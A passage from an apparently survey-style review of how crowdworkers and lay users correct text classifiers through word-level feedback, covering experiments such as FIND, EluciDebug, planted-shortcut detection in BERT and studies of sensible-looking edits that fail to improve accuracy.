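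The phrases in the clouds suggest why. A cloud with "she supervises nursing students" points to a nurse, and one with "these girls are terrible" points to abuse, so most workers answered that way and the features stayed. Their answers were reasonable, but each feature mixed a genuine clue with a shortcut, and the workers had to accept or reject the two together. Removing other features may then have made the abuse classifier rely more on the mixed ones, the effect Khani and Liang had observed.

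The third experiment again used the messages about atheism and Christianity, with headers and footers already removed. Workers voted to reject about 14 of the 30 features. The macro F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Many of the prominent words for atheism had been names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, which workers could recognize as irrelevant without knowing the dataset.

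The clothing reviews contained subtler accidental patterns. One feature responded to "my", then a number, then "year old", because parents often mention a child's age when they praise a product. The workers voted to reject six features, including this one. On music reviews, the macro F1 score rose only from 0.695 to 0.701, and on reviews of mixed products accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.7%. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explain that most of this network's features were relevant to begin with, so there was less to repair. A small gain therefore doesn't always mean that people overlooked a fault.

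### Getting careful answers

The most common safeguard against careless answers from crowdworkers is to check their records. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which asked crowdworkers to check descriptions of neurons in image models, accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. It paid them five cents for about 15 seconds of work. Such a record shows that a worker's earlier customers were satisfied, but it may not show whether the worker is good at recognising shortcuts.

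A second safeguard is to test whether people understand the task. *NewsUnfold* (2024) describes a study in which 240 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, gave feedback on sentences that a classifier had highlighted as biased or unbiased. They first took a short test on what media bias is, and anyone who failed it twice had to leave the study. Participants could also report that they had clicked through inattentively, so that the researchers could discard their data.

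*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), an experiment with word feedback, used the most thorough checks. In it, 149 people on Prolific reviewed online comments flagged by a toxicity classifier, starting with a practice comment that contained two attention checks. The researchers searched the logs for gaps of more than five minutes between comments and for comments reviewed in one to three seconds. After reviewing the comments, participants answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

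These scores are some of the little evidence on whom to recruit. Experience with AI had almost no correlation with understanding (0.006), although few participants had much experience. People's own ratings of how well they understood the system had almost none either (0.014). Those who engaged more with the explanations scored slightly higher (0.194). A researcher who wants competent participants would therefore do better to test their understanding than to ask about their experience or how well they think they understand. But the experiment did not measure whether people with higher scores gave better word feedback, or compare participants who passed the checks with those who did not.

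The usual reason for combining several answers is that a majority is less likely to be wrong than a single worker. If each of ten workers has a 30% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong in about 5% of cases and the vote will be tied in another 10%. This calculation doesn't hold when the workers share a mistake or the question is misleading, as it was for the clouds that mixed gender with abuse. Ten votes then give the same answer as one but look more reliable.

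In FIND, a single annotator with a stricter rule reduced bias more than ten workers did with a looser one. This suggests that a precise instruction can matter more than additional people, but the crowd never tried the stricter rule, so the difference may be due to the annotator instead. In the abuse task, the annotator also rejected 18 of the 30 features, compared with 12 for the crowd, and the F1 score dropped further than it did with the crowd.

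### Planted shortcuts and newer classifiers

When researchers plant the shortcut words themselves, they know which words should be removed, as they did not in these experiments. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, did this with film reviews and BERT, a pretrained transformer language model. They inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews, replaced the names in them with one of six common first names, or used male pronouns in positive reviews and female pronouns in negative ones. In the test reviews, the planted words did not predict whether a review was positive or negative.

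Nine graduate students, all with experience of similar models, tried to identify the planted words by looking at ten misclassified reviews for each of three kinds of explanation. They could also enter their own texts and see how the classifier handled them.

| Explanation | Planted shortcuts identified | Own texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
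| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The second row is closest to what lay participants usually see, and even trained people missed about two thirds of the shortcuts in that condition. Most people gave up early when shown whole training reviews. Nine people are too few for precise rates, but the low figures suggest that the LIME experiment should not be taken as proof that shortcuts are generally easy to spot. A neutral adjective looks far less out of place in a film review than "Posting" does in an argument about God.

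Part of the difficulty is that an explanation can leave out the shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also examined a natural shortcut, the ratings such as "8/10" that some reviewers include. Altering these ratings could change the predicted verdict in more than a third of the reviews that contained one. Yet the explanation method in the table's second row placed a number among its top five words for only 78% of those reviews. For the rest, a person who looked only at those five words had no rating to reject.

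In an easier case, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 participants mentioned snow as something the classifier might use, and afterwards 25 did. The participants were graduate students and professors because the researchers thought the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations.

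Later experiments on images included people with less training. In *Clarify* (2024), 26 non-experts described a model's errors in their own words, and the researchers used the descriptions to correct the model. With each person's best description, the model's accuracy on its worst group of images averaged 69.8% for bird photographs and 83.6% for celebrity portraits. Participants also found faults the researchers had not known about, such as a tendency to misclassify people with "dirty blonde" hair.

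Whether people know what to look for may matter a great deal. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged whether a classifier of dog breeds was reliable. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. They concluded that explanations may be ineffective for detecting spurious signals that people don't already know about. The workers who judged the surgeon and nurse clouds had, in effect, been warned, so their success does not show that they would have noticed the gender bias unprompted.

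Of the text studies from these years, the one on online comments with 149 participants has the most relevant design. Its classifier, Detoxify, is built on BERT. The participants, who were not specialists, saw the ten words with the largest LIME weights and could change a word's weight or class or add their own words. The researchers measured trust, engagement and understanding but planted no shortcuts, so the study has no hit rate.

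One of its comments shows why such a rate would be hard to define for a transformer. The writer complains that political correctness has banned "bastard", "a perfectly good word". LIME gave "bastard" a weight of 0.829 towards "toxic", and the next word only 0.030. Whether the comment is toxic depends on whether the writer is using the insult or discussing it. A participant who thinks the prediction is wrong can only mark down "bastard", although the word is good evidence of toxicity in most comments that contain it.

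Specialists have found shortcuts in BERT classifiers by looking at displays of important words. In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), an expert noticed that "dvd" counted towards a negative verdict and deleted it from 53 training texts. Comparable evidence for lay participants is missing. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, only two used pretrained language models, and both relied on selected participants. The three crowdsourced studies used a support vector machine, convolutional networks and Naive Bayes. None had planted decoys in text, although *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had called for collections of decoy datasets. Older classifiers are still in use. Participants in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) corrected the top five words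 of a Naive Bayes classifier that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks.

Some recent work with language models changes what people are asked to do. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people without programming experience labelled examples, wrote rules or described in plain language which comments they wanted removed. They told the classifier what to do without inspecting its reasons. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose possible shortcuts as logical expressions over the text, then runs a causal test to check whether the classifier depends on them.

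## Lay people choosing a classifier's words in controlled sessions

The crowdworkers who repaired the atheism classifier could only delete words, and no comparison group labelled texts instead. Kulesza and colleagues included such a group in their 2015 study of EluciDebug, the prototype email sorter in which people drag a word's bar to change its weight. They recruited 77 people from a university and the local community who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program, with explanations and word feedback. The other 37 used a version without either and could only label messages.

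### Thirty minutes with EluciDebug

The program sorted messages from the hockey and baseball newsgroups into two folders. It started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Participants got a short tutorial on how to use the program, but not on how it made predictions. They practised for three minutes on messages about space and medicine, then had 30 minutes to "make the computer's predictions as accurate as possible".

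For each message, the full program showed a cloud of the words behind the prediction. A word's colour indicated which sport it favoured, and its size how strongly. A separate chart listed every word the classifier used, with a hockey bar and a baseball bar for each. The list started with the ten words that had the highest information gain in the ten labelled messages. Participants could delete words, type in new ones or drag the bars. While they typed a new word, the program showed how many messages contained it, so they could see whether it would make much difference.

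A black line on each bar marked the probability the classifier calculated from the data. Dragging the hockey bar above the line raised the word's smoothing term for hockey, which in effect added imaginary occurrences of the word to the real ones.

Kulesza and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of messages in a folder that belong there, and recall is the share of all messages on that folder's sport that end up in it. A classifier that put a tenth of the hockey messages, and no other messages, in the hockey folder would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, but an F1 of 0.18.

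### Word feedback compared with labels

| Average per participant | Labels only | Explanations and word feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages viewed | 296 | 151 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | – | 34.5 |
| Words removed | – | 8.2 |
| Word weights adjusted | – | 18.3 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 if the classifier used all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |

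People with the full program removed an average of 8.2 words, 7.4 of them from the program's original ten. Many of those ten were probably poor evidence, because ten messages are too few to tell a useful word from a coincidence. If a word unrelated to either sport occurs in three of the ten messages, there is a one in six chance that all three are in the same folder. Messages contain many such words, so some will look like good clues. Kulesza and colleagues did not test the deletions separately from the added words, adjusted weights and labels, so the final score does not show how good the deletions were.

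The difference between 0.85 and 0.77 also depends on a restriction in the program. In the labels-only version, the classifier always used ten words, which it chose again after each new label. In the full version, it ended up with about 36 words on average. The length of the list may not have mattered much, since Kulesza and colleagues had found in earlier tests that automatically chosen lists of 10 to 50 words worked about equally well. But most text classifiers use all or nearly all the words in their training texts. When the researchers retrained the participants' classifiers this way, the labels-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87.

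For this second comparison, Kulesza and colleagues used only the participants' labels, not their feedback about words. An ordinary classifier trained on the full-program group's labels scored 0.87, while the classifiers that used the group's word choices scored 0.85. Word feedback clearly helped a classifier limited to a short list of words, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would have improved one that could use the whole vocabulary.

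Each action by the full-program group improved the classifier more, partly because that group took fewer actions and early improvements come more easily. But even after the same number of actions, the labels-only group was never ahead, including when all words were in use. Taking fewer actions didn't save time, however, since both groups had the same half hour, and labelling a message about sport is quick. Word feedback is more useful when labels are scarce, such as when someone has received only a handful of emails about the office hockey pool. It can also distract people from labelling. Three participants with the full program labelled nothing, whereas everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

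According to *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, researchers generally agree that word feedback needs fewer actions than labelling for a comparable result, but disagree on whether it improves performance. In that paper's own experiment, 37 participants first labelled 100 YouTube comments according to their own taste, and these labels were the standard for judging their filters. They then had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to a language model. Describing the comments generally produced better filters faster, mainly because it caught more of the comments that people wanted removed. Participants still found keyword rules easiest when they had a particular topic or event in mind.

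### Obvious and subtle words

After the session, Kulesza and colleagues tested how well participants understood the classifier. They gave participants three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then 12 new messages. For each new message, participants had to say which topic the classifier would choose and why. Only the reasons earned points, up to a total of 24.

The researchers had written each message so that a single factor decided the prediction. In some messages, it was an obvious word that anybody would connect with the topic. In others, it was a subtle word that people don't normally connect with the topic but that appeared in the topic's training messages. In the rest, it was the number of training messages in each folder.

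The full-program group averaged 15.8 points, 52% more than the labels-only group's 10.4. Most of the gap came from subtle words, on which the groups scored 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. Their scores on obvious words, 7.3 and 6.7, did not differ significantly. Neither group understood the effect of folder size. They scored 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8 on it, and most people in both groups got no points, although the full program had shown a chart of it beside every prediction.

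This result matters for correction because a shortcut is often a subtle word in this sense, such as a poster's name, and people who expect a classifier to use only sensible words have no reason to look for one. However, the full-program group could see a chart of the important words during the test, and the other group could not. Their higher score shows that they could read and apply the chart, but not how much they had learned from half an hour of use. Participants also had to predict the classifier's decisions, not judge whether its reasons were good.

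Participants who scored higher on the test tended to have better classifiers, with a correlation of 0.28. This is weak evidence that understanding led to better corrections, because Kulesza and colleagues calculated the correlation over all 77 people, and the group with explanations had both higher test scores and higher F1.

### The design rules

Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug according to a set of design rules. Explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming people, and people should be able to make corrections directly in the explanation. Three further rules cover what happens after a correction:

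- **Always honour feedback.** Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats by Yang and Newman, who found that people are less willing to keep giving feedback to a system that appears to disregard it. This is why EluciDebug recalculates the smoothing term as labels arrive, which stops an adjustment from fading.
- **Make corrections reversible.** People can make a classifier worse, so EluciDebug has an undo button with no limit on the number of steps.
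- **Show small changes.** A correction may shift many predictions slightly without changing any folder. EluciDebug marks each rise in confidence with a green arrow and each fall with a red one, and gives messages that have just changed folder a grey background.

The experiment compared one whole package with another, so it did not test any of these rules separately. Participants rated the full program as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 on a six-point scale), and the researchers found no difference in perceived workload. One person with the full program "felt in control of all the settings", while one in the labels-only group remarked, "That was a long 30 minutes." The undo button, the arrows, or simply having more to do than label messages may partly explain these reactions. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test other versions of the full program, such as one without the undo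 button or one that sometimes ignored corrections.

Showing changes immediately may not always be best. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a program in which people label both texts and words. It was fast enough to update after every click, but users found this frustrating because words they were about to label moved or disappeared. Settles added a button so that users could decide when to update. Kulesza and colleagues expected that explanations would frustrate people who had no way to correct the classifier. None of their groups received explanations alone, but later experiments varied explanations and feedback separately.

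### Recognising useful words in a list

The EluciDebug scores reflect people's choice of words together with everything else they did. Raghavan and colleagues measured word choice separately in the study described earlier, in which people judged one word or short phrase at a time. On average, 58% of the words and phrases people chose were among the 20 with the highest information gain (precision), and people found 65% of those 20 (recall).

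For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on 50 labelled texts and had it rank the words. Its top words had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.38 against the same 20, so people who had read none of the texts identified the useful words better than the classifier did. They also agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On average, people took 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a text, so they could judge about five words in the time it took to label one text.

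Some of the mistakes came from seeing the words without context. One participant rejected "ct", one of the most useful words for recognising news about company earnings, because she did not realise until she read the articles that it stood for "cents". Knowing which words are likely to matter can be easier than classifying the text. Another participant, who had no background in finance, often confused earnings reports with news of acquisitions, but she found 14 of the 20 useful words and picked only five wrong ones.

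Raghavan and colleagues then used these judgements in a simulation. As the classifier learned from labelled texts, the program also selected words and looked up participants' earlier judgements of them. For a classifier that picked out baseball messages, the word judgements raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.60 after seven labelled texts, and from 0.63 to 0.70 after 22. The gain was much larger for news about Hurricane Mitch, where F1 after seven texts rose from 0.04 to 0.60. The name "Mitch" appears in 42% of the articles about that storm and in none of those about another, Hurricane George, and a person can recognise it as a clue before reading any articles. For this topic, further word judgements added little after about ten rounds.

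For several topics, the words the participants chose worked nearly as well as a perfect selection of the top 20. However, seven of the eight participants studied computer science or worked for an information technology company, and the program suggested all the words.

### Choosing words freely

In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) removed both limits. They recruited 43 people, mostly students, and excluded anyone who studied computer science or knew machine learning. Each participant saw 24 newsgroup messages, six on each of four topics: computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants had 12 minutes to highlight anything that would help a computer recognise the topic in future. They could choose words, phrases, punctuation or several separate words that had to occur together. They were not responding to an explanation and could not reject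 a word.

The researchers compared these choices with those of an "oracle", a program that picked the ten words with the highest information gain for each topic, calculated over the whole labelled collection. No real person could have done this, because the collection included the labels of the test messages.

| Kind of choice | Example | Average number per person | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
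| Word already in the classifier's vocabulary | "sale" | 19.4 | 0.040 |
| Phrase | "space shuttle" | 6.0 | 0.048 |
| Separate words together | "cold" with "flu" | 4.1 | 0.011 |
| Combination with punctuation | "for sale" with "$" | 2.7 | 0.056 |
| Common word the program had discarded | "asking" | 0.1 | 0.036 |

Participants' choices had an average information gain of 0.035, less than half the oracle's 0.078. Pairs of separate words were the weakest choices. "Cold" with "flu" is a sensible clue to a medical message, but few messages contain both words. Phrases and combinations with punctuation, however, had a higher average information gain than the single words, and including everything participants had invented slightly improved the classifiers. For computers and medicine, participants favoured technical terms, which they considered more informative, and their choices varied more between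 people than they did for the other two topics.

Wong and colleagues also examined whether people chose words by meaning. They used ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, to score how closely two terms are related on a scale from −1 to 1. "Horse" and "cow" score 0.89, while "pencil" and "cow" score −0.01. The words participants chose averaged 0.308 for relatedness to the topic, and the oracle's averaged 0.231. Closely related words tended to have more information gain, but relatedness explained only 4% of the variation. So even when people judge a word's meaning correctly, it is a poor guide to how much the word will help a classifier.

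The oracle's first choice for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 participants picked. By the study's measure they all missed the best clue, but they were right to disagree with the oracle on this word, because it has nothing to do with medicine. As in the scikit-learn example, "writes" typically comes from the line that introduces a quotation. It helps to identify medical messages only if people in that group quote one another at a different rate from people in the other three groups.

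Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, analysed the same 43 participants' choices with more learning methods. Their test messages came from the same four newsgroups and the same three weeks of April 1993 as the training messages, so "writes" was as useful in the test as in training. On a held-out test like this, people can raise the classifier's score by choosing useful words, including shortcuts, but not by leaving a shortcut out. The classifier could also use "writes" whether or not anybody had highlighted it. The study is therefore good evidence that lay people can supply useful words, but it doesn't show whether they can remove harmful ones. The EluciDebug experiment let people remove words, but it also tested the classifier on messages from the same newsgroups as the training messages.

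### Learning methods that tolerate poor choices

How much a badly chosen word matters depends on the learning method. Some theorists have studied this for a person who labels texts and names a feature that distinguishes one text from another. Early results assumed that the person never made a mistake. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta, 2020) allowed mistakes and proved limits on the resulting errors that do not grow with the number of features, which is useful for text, where every word is a feature. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) lowered the limits. In the worst case, doubling the number of exceptions to the rules now doubles the part of the limit that depends on them, instead of quadrupling it.

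Das and colleagues tested how well several learning methods tolerate real people's mistakes by giving each method the same word choices. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four topics. The last column covers all the participants' choices, including phrases and combinations.

| Learning method | No chosen words | Oracle's words | Participants' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with added counts | 0.643 | 0.817 | Better than without them |
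| Locally weighted regression | 0.652 | 0.777 | Better than without them |
| Support vector machine with stronger weights for chosen words | 0.635 | 0.749 | Better than without them, but by less |
| Support vector machine with guessed labels | 0.635 | 0.809 | Worse than without them |
| Generalized expectation | – | 0.823 | Worst of all the methods |

Scores were up to about 0.1 lower with participants' words than with the oracle's. Generalized expectation went from the best of these five methods with the oracle's words to the worst with participants' words, so a researcher who had simulated the feedback with an oracle would have picked the wrong method.

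Generalized expectation sets a target for each chosen word, which in this study was to assign about 90% of the messages containing the word to its topic. If somebody chose "cold" for medicine, the method would also push messages about the cold of outer space towards medicine. Das and colleagues explain that the chosen words were the method's only guidance, so the labelled messages could not correct a bad choice. They add that it had worked well in earlier research where people judged suggested words instead of finding their own. Suggestions might therefore improve the feedback, although a program that suggests words by information gain would also suggest "writes".

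The support vector machine with guessed labels used the chosen words to guess labels for unlabelled messages and then learned from those guesses, so one poor word could produce many wrong training examples. Using unlabelled messages was not harmful in itself, since a version of locally weighted regression that also used them scored 0.900 with the oracle's words. When given all the participants' choices, that version was the best of the methods using unlabelled messages.

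Wong and colleagues adapted locally weighted regression, an existing method, to use people's chosen words. For each new message, the method fits a separate classifier in which similar training messages count for more. The chosen words only affect which training messages count as similar. The method scores each topic by adding up the weights of its chosen words in the new message, then subtracting the average of the other topics' totals. Suppose there are four topics and a new message contains "doctor", chosen for medicine, with a weight of 0.4, and "offer", chosen for things for sale, with a weight of 0.3. Medicine gets 0.4 − 0.3/3 = 0.30, things for sale gets 0.3 − 0.4/3 = 0.17, and the other two get −0.7/3 = −0.23. All else being equal, the training messages labelled as medicine have the most influence.

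A bad choice can give the wrong training messages too much influence, but the classifier still learns from real labels and from all the words in those messages. More participants improved the classifier with this method than with the support vector machine that gave chosen words stronger weights, and the worst losses were smaller. But the method must be refitted for every message, so it suits small collections.

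Naive Bayes with added counts did best with participants' words among the methods that used no unlabelled messages. Settles developed it for DUALIST, and it is simpler than locally weighted regression. It adds a fixed number to a chosen word's smoothing term, much as dragging a bar does in EluciDebug. Settles used 50 and found in simulations that any number below 100 gave similar accuracy. On a collection of Reuters news articles, simulated feedback on 100 words gave worse results than feedback on ten, partly because the program had to include words that carried very little information, such as "south" for company acquisitions. Settles expected people to stop before choosing such words.

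With added counts, more data can also outweigh a user's mistake. In the invented example from the first section, "tonight" occurs three times in hockey emails and once in baseball emails, and favours hockey by 2 to 1. If someone wrongly marks it as a baseball word and the program adds 5 to its baseball term, it favours baseball by 1.7 to 1. With ten times as many emails in the same proportions, the added 5 matters much less, and the word favours hockey again, by 1.9 to 1.

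The mistake would not fade in this way in EluciDebug, because the program increases the smoothing term as the data grow. A program that always applies feedback also keeps applying bad feedback, at least until the person notices the error and presses undo.

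## Sensible-looking corrections that do not help: experiments and simulations

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) found that people's corrections to a classifier of film reviews did not improve it on average, even though people could see, before deciding, a score beside each word showing whether the classifier did better with or without it. They relied mainly on what a word meant and much less on the score.

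### Word meaning against a displayed score

In the decision study, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 56 words, one at a time, and judged whether each was relevant for predicting if a film review was positive or negative. The screen showed the word, ten snippets from reviews that contained it, and two scores between 50 and 100, one for a classifier that used the word and one for a classifier that did not. The classifiers did not exist, and Wu and colleagues had invented the scores so that they could vary them independently of the words. They told the workers only that the scores were estimates and could be wrong.

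They measured word meaning with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. They chose words of four strengths, from neutral to strongly emotional, and paired each strength with each of seven levels of score difference, using two words per combination. Some pairings therefore made little sense. "Amazing" came with a score of 52 if the classifier used it and 94 if it did not, while "life" came with 96 if used and 58 if not.

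The researchers then fitted an equation for the log-odds that a worker would call a word relevant:

log-odds = −1.301 + 1.061 S + 3.464 P − 0.621 S P

P is the word's emotional strength, whether positive or negative, and S is the score with the word minus the score without it. The researchers rescaled both to make the coefficients comparable. If P runs from 0 to 1 and S from −1 to 1, which fits their reading of the equation, a typical worker would call a word relevant with these probabilities:

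| Word | Score strongly against it | No difference in score | Score strongly for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 21% | 44% |
| Strongly emotional | 85% | 90% | 93% |

Workers were more likely to reject a neutral word than keep it even when it had the best possible score, and the worst possible score hardly affected their decisions about strongly emotional words. With no difference in score, the odds of keeping a word were 32 times as high for the most emotional kind as for a neutral one. For a neutral word, going from the worst score to the best multiplied the odds by about 8. The workers noticed conflicts, since they took longer when the score contradicted the word's meaning. Afterwards they rated word meaning as more important to their decisions than the score (4.0 against 3.2 on a five-point scale).

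People are sometimes right to ignore the score. If it comes from texts with the same shortcuts as the training data, keeping a prolific poster's name will improve it, but a person is still right to reject the name. However, ignoring the score also leads people to reject useful neutral words.

### Editing a real classifier

For the impact study, Wu and colleagues recruited 25 students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models themselves, so they were not lay people. Each participant edited a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was trained on 400 film reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases of up to three words. Participants saw the 56 items with the highest information gain one at a time, along with the classifier's F1 score with and without each item on 100 other reviews (the *development set*). If they rejected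 an item, the program removed it and retrained the classifier before showing the next. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for the final test.

Participants removed an average of 28 of the 56 items. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test reviews. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that editing did not help than that it did harm. The published standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would normally make a fall of that size significant, so one of the figures may be wrong. Some participants ended with a better classifier, but the researchers could not find anything that distinguished them from the others. Even their test scores went up and down throughout the session.

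A rise on the development set with no rise on the test set is a sign of *overfitting*, which means adapting a model to accidents of one set of texts. The displayed scores were unreliable. They typically differed by four or five points, which is implausibly large for one word out of 6,460. Much of that difference was probably chance, because the development set had only 100 reviews and a random forest comes out slightly differently each time. But participants did not follow the scores closely. By the scores, about 26 of the 56 items should have been removed. Participants who ignored the scores would have removed about 13 of those 26, and the real participants removed 14, so it is unclear why the development score rose as much as it did.

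The possible improvement may also have been small. Participants could remove less than 1% of the words and phrases the classifier used, and removing "amazing" would leave phrases such as "an amazing" in place. When many words carry the same information, the classifier can rely on other words instead of a deleted one, whether or not the deletion was sensible.

The equation for these 25 people was close to the crowdworkers' equation, with coefficients of 1.099 for the score and 3.270 for word meaning. In the questionnaire, they rated the importance of the score at 2.0 out of 5, even lower than the crowdworkers did. This makes it plausible that lay participants would have done no better with a real classifier, but the crowdworkers never edited one.

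The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the test could not measure the benefit of removing a shortcut. Unlike people using EluciDebug, participants also saw each word without any explanation of how the classifier used it. The study is strong evidence against choosing words one at a time to raise accuracy on familiar data, but it provides no evidence on whether people can find and remove shortcuts.

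### Simulated editing sessions

Wu and colleagues then replaced the participants with a simulated user and ran 97,200 editing sessions. The simulated user went through the words in order of information gain and stopped only after rejecting 1,000 changes in a row, so fatigue could not explain a poor result. It accepted changes based on word meaning alone, the development score alone, or a mixture of the two using the 25 practitioners' weights.

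It also edited in three ways. It could delete words, or replace a word with phrases containing it, since "destroy" is ambiguous but "destroy the movie" is not. Or it could take the most badly misclassified text and change features until that text came out right. The researchers had expected the replacements to work best and the text-by-text repairs to work worst. None of the three ways of editing had a significant average effect on the test score, and neither did any of the rules for accepting changes. The exceptions came from other settings:

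| Setting | Average change in test F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 labelled texts | Small gain |
| 1,000 labelled texts | No significant change |
| 5,000 labelled texts | Small loss |
| Film reviews | Small gain |
| Tweets | Small loss |
| Spam and ordinary email | Small loss |
| Logistic regression | Small loss |
| Random forest or support vector machine | No significant change |
| Extreme regularization | Gain, but the classifier stayed poor |

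One fifth of the labelled texts in each run formed the development set. At the extreme setting of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple, the model was too simple to classify well, and editing improved it slightly. Editing also helped in a pilot with only five training texts, but the classifiers were still close to guessing.

More data also made individual results less variable. The standard deviation of the change fell from about 0.019 with 500 texts to 0.009 with 5,000. The number of texts affected the final score more than the editing did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that people's time may be better spent labelling.

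The simulated corrections lacked some of what a person would know. SentiWordNet rates "Oscar" as neutral, though in a film review it is usually praise. Its scores are even less suitable for spam. A word's emotional strength has no clear connection with whether an email is spam, so the loss on email may reflect a poor imitation of human knowledge. The simulations also applied every change as a firm command, whereas several methods described earlier, such as user co-training, treat a person's word choices as one source of evidence among others.

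### Words that look wrong but are informative

People also make corrections that seem right but remove good evidence. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied this by training a logistic regression classifier on Amazon reviews for each of five product categories, using 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews per category. The word "problems" predicted a positive review, and in reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative one.

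"Problems" can signal a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" can signal a negative one because buyers expect a car part to fit and seldom mention it unless it does not. The classifiers gave each word a single weight regardless of context. They also discarded very common words, which usually include "no", so they could not distinguish "no problems" from "problems". If 60 of every 100 reviews containing "problems" are positive, the word on its own favours a positive verdict by 1.5 to 1, even though the other 40 reviews are complaints.

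Every classifier had an F1 of at least 0.90 on 10,000 other reviews, and for the main experiment Qu and colleagues used only words whose removal made a classifier significantly worse. These associations were therefore not accidents of sparse data, and a conscientious participant who deleted "problems" would have made the classifier worse on similar reviews.

In that experiment, 300 people recruited through Prolific each judged four such words. For each word, they said whether it indicated a positive or negative review, listed situations in which a customer might use it that way, and decided whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence. A group of 50 who received no help chose the right direction 50% of the time. They chose the right direction and said the word should count 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The words had been selected for being puzzling, so these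 figures do not show how well people judge ordinary words.

The other five groups saw information from the training data: 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, common phrases containing it, a pie chart of how many reviews containing it were positive or negative, or the chart with either the reviews or the phrases. The table shows where each group did significantly better than the group without help.

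| Information shown | Right direction | Right direction and word should count | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | Narrowly missed | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart led people to the right answer but did not help them explain it. People who saw only the chart rated the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people who had no help, while both groups given a combination of forms of help rated it higher on all three. No form of help made people more confident in their answers.

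The right answer was always to keep the word, so the experiment cannot show whether people understood better or were just more willing to agree. A pie chart for "Posting" in the newsgroup messages would show that 99% of the texts containing it were about atheism, which might persuade people to keep the word even though it is a shortcut. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a word without knowing why it matters. Phrases seem safer, since they would probably reveal that "Posting" comes from message headers. To find out, researchers would have to mix shortcuts with informative words and see whether people keep only the informative ones.

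Whether deleting a word helps a classifier also depends on which reviews it will classify. "Minutes" suggests a positive review of car products, which customers can often install in minutes, but a negative review of pet products, which sometimes break within minutes. Deleting the word from a classifier for car products would make it less accurate on further reviews of car products, but could make it more accurate on reviews of pet products.

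### Feedback that repeats the training data

Showing people statistics from the training data has another drawback. If they adjust their answers towards those statistics, the same data influence the model twice, once directly and once through the feedback. Any accidental pattern in the data then seems to have human support, although the person only repeated it.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) tested a remedy with 48 university students and researchers. The model predicted star ratings for kitchen products from 824 terms, which were words and two-word phrases, but it had only 500 training reviews. Participants used sliders to say how likely each of 70 terms was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's own estimates for the other. Daee and colleagues excluded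 three people who had skipped most questions or finished implausibly fast, which left 23 in the first group and 22 in the second.

People who saw the estimates gave answers that correlated more closely with them (0.46 on average) than people who did not (0.33). For "heavy", which had an estimate of 0.20, people who saw the estimate answered 0.36 on average and people who did not answered 0.52. Differences for single words are weak evidence, however, because only four of the 70 terms differed at the usual significance level, about as many as chance would produce.

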